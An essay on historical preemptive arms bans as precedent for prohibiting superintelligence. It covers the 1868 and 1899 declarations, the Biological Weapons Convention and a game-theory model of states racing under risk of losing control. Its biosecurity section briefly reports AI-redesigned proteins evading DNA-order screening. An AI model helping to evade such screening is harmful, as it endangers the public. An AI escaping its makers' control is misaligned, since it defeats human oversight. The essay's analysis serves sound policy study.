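# Preemptive international bans on technologies as precedent for prohibiting superintelligence

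## What a preemptive ban is and how one is made

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that states agree on before a technology exists or comes into wide use. There have been few. In 1868 a conference of mostly European governments renounced small explosive bullets, which armies had only begun to adopt. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and others promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in 1995 a conference in Vienna outlawed the use of lasers built to blind soldiers permanently. People who want governments to prohibit superintelligent AI cite these bans, and arms control more broadly, as evidence that a prohibition is possible.

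Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same supplement, they offer the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as "some precedent" for checking compliance. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state gains from a technology nobody can control, so in principle all governments should be able to agree to a ban. Aaron Scher is more guarded in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. He said that states have done the things such a treaty would require "to some extent", but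 warned against concluding that the treaty as a whole would be normal.

Chemical weapons are an odd example of a preemptive ban. Armies used gas against one another for much of the First World War, and the treaty that outlawed possessing the weapons dates from 1993. So the strength of the precedent depends largely on which bans one counts and exactly what each one forbade.

### Superintelligence, and what counts as early

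Superintelligence roughly means AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though the exact definition is disputed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open call for a prohibition, describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened this to AI "vastly more capable than humans". Browne adds the capacity to evade human control, which makes the danger part of the definition. Under his definition, a system that its operators could reliably control would not be superintelligent, even if it met the Statement's definition.

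In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of weapons, distinguished three kinds of rules by their timing. *Ex ante* rules come before a weapon's first use in battle, *in media res* rules come while it is new and in limited use, and *post facto* rules come after long and wide use. The term "preemptive ban" usually covers both *ex ante* and *in media res* rules. Superintelligence does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it does not exist yet but companies already sell the systems from which it would probably be developed.

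Scharre and Lamberth write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that banning a weapon early is easier in some ways, because no military depends on it yet and no faction inside the bureaucracy has a stake in defending it. But nobody knows yet how useful or horrible the weapon will be, and the drafters may guess wrong about its form. In 1899, for example, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a preemptive ban is more likely to succeed when it names a weapon's intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers does, than when it relies on technical details. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because developers build general systems for no single purpose.

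### What a ban can forbid

A ban can apply at any stage in the life of a technology, and most apply at only one or two.

- Research: arms control treaties rarely touch it. Even the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 starts at development.
- Development: that convention forbids states to develop biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical ones.
- Testing: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended its parties' nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.
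- Possession: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles.
- Transfer: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its nuclear-armed members to hand the weapons to anyone else, while letting them keep their own.
- Deployment: the Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor and does nothing about nuclear weapons elsewhere.
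- Use: the 1868 declaration forbade firing explosive bullets in war. Making and storing them stayed legal.

Scharre and Lamberth tabulate 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws of war to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. By a count of their entries, sixteen forbade only use. Five forbade development: the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and the regional treaties that created nuclear-free zones. All five cover kinds of weapons that armed forces had already used. The nearest exception is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Scharre and Lamberth class it as a limit on deployment, but Article V also barred the two parties from developing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

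A superintelligence prohibition would have to apply at the development stage. A blinding laser in a warehouse harms nobody, so a rule against firing it prevents most of the harm. A rule against using superintelligence would work only if whoever built it could keep it switched off or confined, which advocates of a prohibition doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and stop AI research on the path to smarter-than-human systems, a restriction with no equivalent in the Biological Weapons Convention.

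### How a treaty comes to bind

States first negotiate a treaty in a standing forum or at a special conference. Their delegates then adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state. Governments sign the treaty to signal that they intend to join it, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Full consent normally comes with ratification, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Ratification can take decades. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and bacteriological warfare in 1925 and ratified it in 1975.

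A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it, usually after a set number have done so. The blinding-laser protocol needed twenty ratifications and took from October 1995 to July 1998 to enter into force. The drafters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a far harder condition, ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors. Several of them have not ratified, and the treaty is still not in force. Drafters of a superintelligence treaty would face the same choice between a low threshold, which would bring the treaty into force quickly but perhaps without the states that matter, and a high one, which would give each of those states a veto.

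A treaty in force binds only its parties. The governments that met in 1868 renounced explosive bullets "in case of war among themselves" (quoted in Finabel, 2026), so they remained free to use them against anyone else. This gap is limited for a battlefield weapon, but advocates of prohibiting superintelligence fear a single builder anywhere, so one capable state outside the treaty could defeat its purpose.

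Many disarmament forums work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, the fourth of which is the laser ban. As of July 2024, the convention had 127 parties and the laser protocol 110, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The same forum has also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. After eight years of these discussions, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks, according to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022). A majority can sometimes get around a block. When India blocked the test-ban text in Geneva in 1996, supporters of the text took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, though India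 has still not signed it.

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after a notice period, which is three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, so its neighbours had some time to react. A state that left a superintelligence treaty with its chips and engineers still in place might need much less time to build the banned system.

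Bans also vary in duration. The 1899 declaration on balloon bombing lapsed after five years, whereas most later treaties have no end date. The Future of Life Institute's Statement calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, along with public support.

Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little to no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing cities in the Second, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without signing an agreement. On this account, states held back mostly because they feared the other side would retaliate in kind. That deterrent depends on a rival still being able to retaliate, and it is at least unclear that whichever state built superintelligence first would expect its rivals to have that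 ability.

### The precedents side by side

The table lists the main cases, along with three later or broader treaties (on Antarctica, chemical weapons and landmines) for comparison. The years and most descriptions of what each agreement forbids come from Scharre and Lamberth.

| Year | What the agreement forbids | Did the technology exist, and had anyone used it? | Did the leading powers join? | Inspection |
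|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | Use of explosive bullets under 400 grams in wars between parties | Existed, not in wide use | The main European powers did | None |
| 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years | Existed; Austria had sent balloon bombs over Venice in 1849 | Most did; Britain refused | None |
| 1899 | Use of shells that spread asphyxiating gas | Not yet developed | France, Germany and Russia did; Britain in 1907; the United States never | None |
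| 1959 | Military activity in Antarctica | Weapons existed; nobody had armed the continent | Yes | Parties may visit each other's stations |
| 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Nuclear weapons existed and the United States had used them; none known in orbit | Yes | Visits to Moon installations only |
| 1971 | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Weapons existed; none known there | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain did; China in 1991; France never | Observation by other parties; complaint to the UN Security Council |
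| 1972 | Developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | Existed; Japan had used them in China | Yes, France and China in 1984 | None; complaint to the Security Council |
| 1972 | Nationwide missile defence, and developing certain types of it | Existed; the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow | Both parties were the leading powers | None; each side used its own satellites |
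| 1976 | Hostile use of environmental modification | Existed; the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia | The United States and Soviet Union did; France never | None; complaint to the Security Council |
| 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | Existed; wide use | Yes | Yes, by a standing international body |
| 1995 | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | Prototypes existed; no wide use | Yes, the United States in 2009 | None |
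| 1997 | Antipersonnel landmines, from development to use | Existed; wide use | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | None; states report on their stockpiles |
| 2005 | Human cloning (a UN declaration, not binding) | Cloned animals existed; no confirmed human clone | Split: the United States for, Britain and China against | None |

Armed forces had already used balloon bombs, germ weapons and weather modification before diplomats met to ban them, though the bans can look preemptive at a glance. Only two of the thirteen rows concern something nobody had yet made, the gas shell and the human clone. The gas declaration collapsed within sixteen years, and the cloning declaration is not binding. The treaties on Antarctica, orbit and the seabed barred existing weapons from new places.

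Inspection is just as rare. An essay from the Hoover Institution credits the chemical convention's success partly to its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and to that body's intrusive powers. Its inspectors look for substances that chemists had catalogued for decades, and inspectors at Antarctic stations look for ordinary military equipment. No row of the table describes inspectors who had to search for something whose form was still unknown.

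### Few cases, and hand-picked ones

Thirteen rows are a small sample, and they are not fully independent. Scharre and Lamberth stress that bans build on earlier bans: the 1899 rule on expanding bullets built on the 1868 declaration, the cluster munitions treaty on the landmine treaty, and the modern rules on chemical and biological weapons on very old prohibitions of poison. Counting each of these as a separate trial exaggerates the evidence. It is also unclear what a ban on superintelligence would build on, since there is no ancient revulsion against very intelligent machines.

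Selection bias is the worse problem. Someone looking for precedents is likely to remember the bans that exist and forget the proposals that failed, such as the attempts to abolish the submarine in 1899 and again in 1921–22. States also choose what to ban, and if they mostly ban technologies they never much wanted, their later restraint is weak evidence that the bans had any effect. Whether a ban seems successful also depends on when one judges it. The balloon declaration would have seemed a good precedent in 1903, before it expired.

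The sample is larger if it includes technologies restrained without a treaty. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* lists several that societies have held back by other means, including nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Efficacy of AI activism* adds Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, and guesses that activists deserve 30 to 50 per cent of the credit. It acknowledges that none of these campaigns faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The larger sample shows that restraint is more common than a list of treaties suggests, though much of it is national and reversible.

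Looking at more cases does not turn up a close match either. In the online discussion *What does it take to ban a thing*, one participant tried to think of something that governments had banned purely because it might end humanity, and could not. The best candidate anyone offered was CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, but their manufacturers had profitable substitutes to sell.

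These cases can help explain why particular bans held or failed, but they are too few, connected and hand-picked to give a probability that a superintelligence ban would work. Six conditions behind those outcomes are worth testing to see whether superintelligence meets them.

The first condition is that states expect little value from the technology, since they most easily give up what they do not expect to need. Trager writes that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". Whether all governments could agree, as Browne hopes, therefore depends on whether they come to see superintelligence as uncontrollable or as a prize. The second condition is a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed. Any officer could follow the rule "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth doubt that this could ever be true of "no AI". The third condition is stigma, meaning moral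 disapproval so strong that a government suffers politically for having the technology at all.

The next condition is agreement among the capable states, which is easier when there are fewer of them; the ABM Treaty needed two. Breaches must also be detectable. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a developer can change software after inspectors leave. Finally, the ban must last. Scharre and Lamberth record several Cold War agreements as successes that collapsed once power had spread beyond two rivals. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to survive such shifts until someone knew how to build it safely.

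## How a weapon's expected value affects whether a ban holds

Morton William Royse argued in his 1928 book *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare* that governments restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. This is the oldest generalisation about arms control, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants a powerful technology prohibited. Lena Trabucco makes the same point in her essay for the Hoover Institution, writing that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

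If Royse was right that more effective weapons are harder to ban, superintelligence would be about the hardest thing anyone has tried to ban, since the companies and governments pursuing it expect enormous returns. But his rule doesn't specify who judges effectiveness, or when. Before a weapon is in use, governments may make different guesses about its value. Two nineteenth-century bans test the rule fairly well, because a ban on certain bullets mostly held and a ban on bombing from balloons did not.

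### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 they modified it to explode on soft surfaces too, including people. According to an introduction by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), copied in the Swedish database lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use the new version or let any other country take advantage of it, so it proposed that all states renounce it.

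Compassion was probably not the only motive. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, reports that the Russian delegates also feared an arms race and its cost. Small arms had barely changed for a century before the 1840s, but after that each new rifle soon made the last one obsolete. A government that expects to lose such a race, or to spend heavily without gaining an advantage, has a selfish reason to stop it.

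Others saw more to lose from a ban. A British officer, Major Fosbery, had designed an explosive bullet to help troops judge distances in mountains, and he noted its "strong moral effect" on the enemy. The British delegates argued that regulation would hold back weapons development and was unwise when nobody knew what weapons were coming. The Swedish delegation agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". Prussia had asked for wider negotiations on new weapons, but these produced only a principle in the preamble, that weapons which uselessly aggravate suffering go beyond the legitimate aim of war.

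The delegates agreed to renounce explosive and incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grammes, an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. They thought explosive bullets unnecessary because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, whereas an artillery shell could disable many men at once. Royse's rule therefore held within the treaty, since states gave up small explosive projectiles but kept large ones.

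The parties also kept exceptions to the ban. Britain secured the clause that confined it to wars among the parties, which left Britain free to fire explosive bullets in its colonies. Under another clause in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the obligation ends for everyone as soon as one state outside the agreement joins either side in a war.

Modern armies use explosive rounds that appear to break the 1868 rule, including 12.7-millimetre machine-gun bullets and the shells of 20-millimetre cannon on vehicles and aircraft. Trobec argues that the core of the law has survived and that states have adjusted their interpretation of it to fit how they now fight. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it also suggests that the ban held best where armies had the least use for explosive rounds.

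Expanding bullets are a harder test, because one great power badly wanted them. Smokeless powder had allowed armies to switch to narrower bullets in hard metal jackets, which made small wounds. British officers found that men hit by the new rifles in colonial wars often kept fighting, so the munitions works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. Trobec notes in the second part of the study (Finabel, 2026) that the soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also tended to deform and expand on impact.

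The dum-dum bullet did not explode, so it fell outside the wording of the 1868 declaration, but critics in Parliament said it broke the spirit of the agreement. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullet by arguing that "civilised" soldiers stopped fighting when wounded and "savages" did not. The Spectator reported in June that the vote had left Ardagh and his American colleague in a minority of two. Hansard records that within days John Dillon, an Irish MP, asked in the Commons whether Ardagh had spoken for the government.

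The conference then banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Britain held out until 1907, when it accepted the rule because its reputation was suffering, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet. So a state gave up a weapon it thought effective, which Royse's rule would not predict. But Britain could manage without expanding bullets, because they made a rifle somewhat more lethal and no government believed they would decide a war between great powers.

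Compliance was also uneven. Trabucco points out in the Hoover Institution essay that many colonial powers claimed the rule covered only wars among European nations. Nobody had the means to check or punish them. Police forces around the world still use expanding bullets.

### Bombs from balloons, then from aeroplanes

The same conference banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons drifted and their crews could not aim well, so states gave up little by pausing. Delegates set a time limit because they expected steerable, more accurate airships soon and wanted to be free to reconsider the ban when those arrived.

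This ban failed because governments changed their minds about how valuable bombing was, not because its drafters had overlooked the aeroplane. The text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase wide enough to include aircraft that nobody had yet flown.

The 1899 ban expired on 4 September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. When a second Hague conference took up renewal in 1907, the great powers almost exactly swapped sides. According to the Dutch government's lists of parties, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia all ratified the 1899 ban, but Britain did not join it (Overheid.nl, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*). Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, but those five powers did not join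 it (Overheid.nl, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*).

France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and thought bombing might prove decisive in their favour. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, a senior British general, had encouraged experiments with balloon bombing because superior weapons could make up for a small army, but by 1907 the British government worried that aircraft would undercut its navy's supremacy.

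The renewed ban was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. The ban is therefore formally still in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. This has made no practical difference. France and Germany had stayed out, so the ban did not bind either of them in the First World War. The delegates of 1907 did add the words "by whatever means" to the land warfare rule against attacking undefended towns, but the rule did not protect towns with troops or guns in them.

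An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, over what is now Libya, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Italy had not joined the renewed ban, and the Ottoman Empire had signed it but not ratified it. In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a body of leading jurists, had already given up on prohibition and accepted war from the air, provided that such warfare put civilians in no greater danger than war by land or sea.

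By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. A commission of jurists drew up the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but the powers concerned never adopted them. At the League of Nations' disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. The proposal failed, partly because some delegates feared that states could turn civil aircraft into bombers.

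Public revulsion was strong throughout, and it rose again in 1937 after German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica. Governments pledged at the start of the Second World War not to target civilians, but within a few years they were burning whole cities. The American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed around 100,000 people by common estimates, and the atomic bombings followed that August. Royse published his book about halfway through this sequence, and later events supported his argument.

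The balloon case also bears on when to attempt a ban. Acting early means acting before anyone knows what a weapon will do, a trade-off called Collingridge's dilemma, from a 1980 book. In a 2019 post for the ICRC on autonomous weapons, Neil Renic argues that the best opportunity probably comes when people expect a battle-ready version imminently. The blinding-laser ban benefited from such a moment. But 1907 was arguably that moment for the bomber, and the prospect of a working weapon drove the leading powers away from a ban. Imminence seems to help only when states expect the weapon to be nasty and not especially useful.

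### Support from states that expect to lose

Royse's rule treats a weapon's effectiveness only as an obstacle to a ban, but these cases show that it can also win votes for one. Britain supported renewing the bombing ban in 1907 because it saw bombing as a serious threat to its navy. British commentators complained in 1899 that the other European powers wanted dum-dums banned to take a useful weapon away from Britain, and they were partly right. Russia's fear of an expensive arms race fits the same pattern. A state has good reason to want a weapon forbidden to everyone if it expects a rival to gain more from the weapon than it would itself.

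States pursue the same interest when they argue over whether old treaties cover new weapons. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, reasons that states behind in a technology prefer to interpret existing law as covering new inventions, because they can then accuse a rival of breaking a rule instead of bargaining for a new one. States that are ahead prefer to treat the invention as unregulated. In the dispute over dum-dum bullets, Britain's rivals argued that the bullet was unlawful because it was too similar to the banned explosive kind, and Britain replied that it did not explode.

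Most governments have no prospect of building superintelligence first, and many might welcome a ban for that reason alone. But their support matters only as far as it influences the countries in the lead. Britain's rivals outvoted it over dum-dum bullets, and it gave way eight years later because, militarily, it had little to lose. Britain could not persuade France and Germany to ban aerial bombing, because they thought they were ahead in something that might win wars. In this respect, superintelligence looks much more like bombing than like dum-dum bullets.

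Support for a ban is unreliable when it depends on what a government expects to gain or lose from the weapon. Britain refused the balloon ban while it hoped to gain from balloons, then supported it once it feared aircraft. A government that backs a prohibition on AI because it is behind may stop supporting it if it catches up.

### What a failed ban leaves behind

A more hopeful reading of the early bans is that even a ban that fails to prevent what it prohibits can supply words and arguments for a later one, since bans build on earlier bans. On this view, it makes sense to judge an early ban both by what it prevented and by what lawyers later built on it.

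The bullet rules influenced later law and practice. The preamble to the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration helped establish the general rule against unnecessary suffering, and American military lawyers still review any new bullet against that rule before the armed forces adopt it. A later ban on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays came from the same principle.

Canfil offers some evidence on why the preamble had wider influence than the clause about 400 grammes. He commissioned 450 national security lawyers to write advice on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. He varied the precision of the treaty, the novelty of the technology and whether the client government badly wanted a permissive answer. General wording made the lawyers more inclined to conclude that the treaty applied, even when the client wanted the opposite answer. Some of them also wanted to protect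 the client from looking like a violator. The lawyers were writing for a contest with prizes, however, and a government with a valuable weapon at stake may take less notice of its lawyers. Canfil's historical comparison supports the same conclusion as his experiment. States stretched the 350 words of the 1925 Geneva Protocol to cover new chemical agents for five decades, but they had to amend the far longer and more exact Chemical Weapons Convention to cover the novichok nerve agents.

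Even the rules on bombing remained influential for decades. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it felt obliged to explain that they made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

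That was 78 years after the balloon declaration, and most of the cities the law might have protected had burned in the meantime. The template argument is historically sound, but it assumes that the world can try again after the first ban fails, which is true for most weapons. People who want superintelligence prohibited think that a first failure could leave no chance to try again, and if they are right, a failed ban would have little value as a template.

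### Two states deciding whether to build

Another difference between these weapons and superintelligence affects Royse's rule. Bullets and bombers were unlikely to endanger the states that made them. If superintelligence might escape its makers' control, its expected value to the builder depends on how likely that is, and could even be negative. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

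Suppose that a state which builds superintelligence alone and keeps control of it gains *a*. If it loses control, it suffers a cost *L*. It puts the probability of losing control at *q*. The expected value of building alone is then

(1 − *q*)*a* − *qL*.

This turns negative when *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *L*). With *a* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 0.1, so a state that sees more than a one-in-ten chance of losing control should not want to build even if it has no competitor. A bigger prize raises the threshold, which matches Royse's rule. If *a* were also 90, a state would accept any risk up to one half. For a weapon with almost no danger to its owner, *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so building is worthwhile at practically any *q*.

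The next version of the example adds a rival. In this version, both states lose *L* if either loses control, and a state loses 10 by falling behind if only its rival succeeds. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so their expected gain and loss from the contest cancel out and only the danger remains. For now, the danger is assumed to be the same whether one state builds or two. The table gives each state's expected result at two values of *q*.

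| Probability of losing control | Both hold back | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 each | Builder −10, the other −26 | −18 each |
| 0.05 | 0 each | Builder +5, the other −14 | −4.5 each |

When both states put *q* at 0.2, each does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −10. If the rival builds, building yields −18 and holding back yields −26. Game theorists call this an assurance problem because each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. The agreement therefore depends on reassurance rather than threats, and the amount of reassurance each state needs depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A state should hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is building below 1 − (1 − *q*)*a*/(*qL*). At *q* = 0.2 that limit is about 56 per cent. At *q* = 0.12, just above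 the threshold for building alone, it is about 19 per cent, so moderate suspicion would be enough to break the agreement.

At *q* = 0.05, trust does not help because each state does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both end up at −4.5 when they could have had 0. A ban would benefit both, but each would want to cheat, so the ban would need penalties and a good chance of catching violators.

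The worst case for a treaty is that states disagree about *q*. Suppose one state puts it at 0.2 and the other at 0.05. The optimistic state builds regardless. The pessimistic state knows this and expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't, so it builds too, although it regards the outcome as a disaster. Because one optimistic state is enough to start a race, Browne's hope that all governments could agree to a ban requires each of them to put *q* above the threshold and know that the others do, not just to agree that a danger exists.

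The model leaves out at least one reason for restraint. Racing probably makes builders careless, so the danger may be greater when two states build than when one does. With the numbers above, if a race raised *q* from 0.2 to more than about 0.29, the pessimistic state would do better to stay out and let its rival proceed alone. Few governments would find that easy to accept, because it would mean trusting a rival with the technology based on a probability that no one can measure directly without building the system.

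Accidents and tests with weaker AI systems could bring estimates of *q* closer together. Governments could still interpret the same evidence differently, and a state that thinks it is ahead has a motive to believe a lower estimate. In 1907, France, Germany and Italy faced no such uncertainty about their own safety. They only had to judge whether bombing would work, and they could watch aircraft improve.

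## Biological weapons: renunciation without inspection

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons it had already built, because the Nixon administration had concluded that the country was better off without them, whatever other governments did. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It has no inspectors. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts its membership at 189 countries.

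States had already used biological weapons in both world wars, so the convention came too late to be a preemptive ban, although people sometimes call it one. In the First World War, German agents infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies. In the Second, Japanese units dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities, and Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island. By 1969 the United States had a stockpile of agents for use against people and crops. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which overlooks the Japanese attacks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed germ warfare, though many of its parties reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons. The 1972 ban on possession was still early in that no major army had come to depend on the weapons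 and biologists were only just learning to splice genes.

### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. A year earlier, nerve agent from an army test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The White House ordered the review on 28 May and received it on 10 November. Nixon made his decision on 25 November.

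Germ weapons take days to make soldiers ill, which is too slow for most battles, and sunlight and wind make their effects hard to predict. A contagious disease can also spread back to the army that released it. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could infect people across very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

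The United States, however, already had nuclear weapons for attacks on that scale. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled Nixon saying privately that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. A biological arsenal therefore added little to what the country could already threaten.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also argued that biological weapons were cheap enough for poor states to make and potentially deadly enough to threaten rich ones. In his view, American research would show other countries how to make them, and the United States had more to lose than to gain from a cheap alternative to the nuclear bomb. Britain had backed the 1907 bombing ban because it feared its rivals' progress, whereas the United States in 1969 was the leading power and feared that weaker states would catch up.

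Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, confined research to defences such as immunisation, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. But under *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the U.S. Department of State, the United States kept its chemical weapons to deter and retaliate. It promised not to use them first, though it exempted tear gas and herbicides, which its forces were using in Vietnam. The review thus ended the less useful programme and kept the more useful one, as Royse's rule would predict.

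In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, including versions that chemists synthesize. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973.

### From one country's decision to a treaty

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, at disarmament talks in Geneva. Soviet diplomats objected because they wanted the same treaty to cover chemical weapons, which the United States would not give up. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft when he announced his decision. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical texts. Governments began signing the convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

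Nixon's decision made the treaty easier to reach. The American armed forces had already lost their programme, so they had little reason to fight an agreement. The United States also had less reason to insist on inspections, a demand that had held up talks on a nuclear test ban for years. It did not intend to rebuild its biological weapons even if the Soviet Union cheated, so detecting a violation would not have changed its plans much. But by disarming first, it left itself nothing to trade for inspections.

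The convention leaves suspected breaches to the UN Security Council. Any party can complain there, but a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. In 2022, Russia made the only formal complaint so far. Most governments dismissed its allegation about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an inquiry.

### A ban on purposes

Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, because legality depends on what a government wants the material for. A government may keep a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. Quantity is evidence of purpose, since vaccine research does not require tonnes of anthrax. The article also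 bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents.

Article I does not list diseases, so its drafters did not have to predict which ones scientists would later discover or invent. In August 2026 researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect only bacteria, but the 1972 text would already cover a virus designed as a weapon to make people ill.

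Checks that depend on recognising known dangers have more trouble keeping up. The same article describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The tests were run on computers and did not establish that the designs were dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study was published. Still, the designs required an update to the suppliers' software but no amendment to the convention.

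The drawback is that purpose is hard to observe. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials said this was defensive research to learn how the device worked, but some arms control experts thought it violated the ban on making such devices. The United States would probably not have accepted the same explanation from an adversary.

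A purpose-based criterion has a more basic problem when applied to superintelligence. A company that built it would probably intend to cure diseases or make money. If the danger comes from losing control of the system, good intentions do not reduce it. A rule that permitted development for peaceful purposes would therefore permit nearly all the work that advocates of a prohibition want to stop. They would need to define the banned technology by what it can do, though they could still follow the drafters in not relying on a fixed list.

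### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, violated it from the start. It expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it signed, and by 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat's scientists worked on agents including antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, while the defence ministry ran its own laboratories.

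Most estimates of Biopreparat's size come from people who worked there. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it had employed more than 30,000 people, and the wider programme about twice as many. By his account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production run. Other researchers have questioned some of his claims, but not that the programme was very large.

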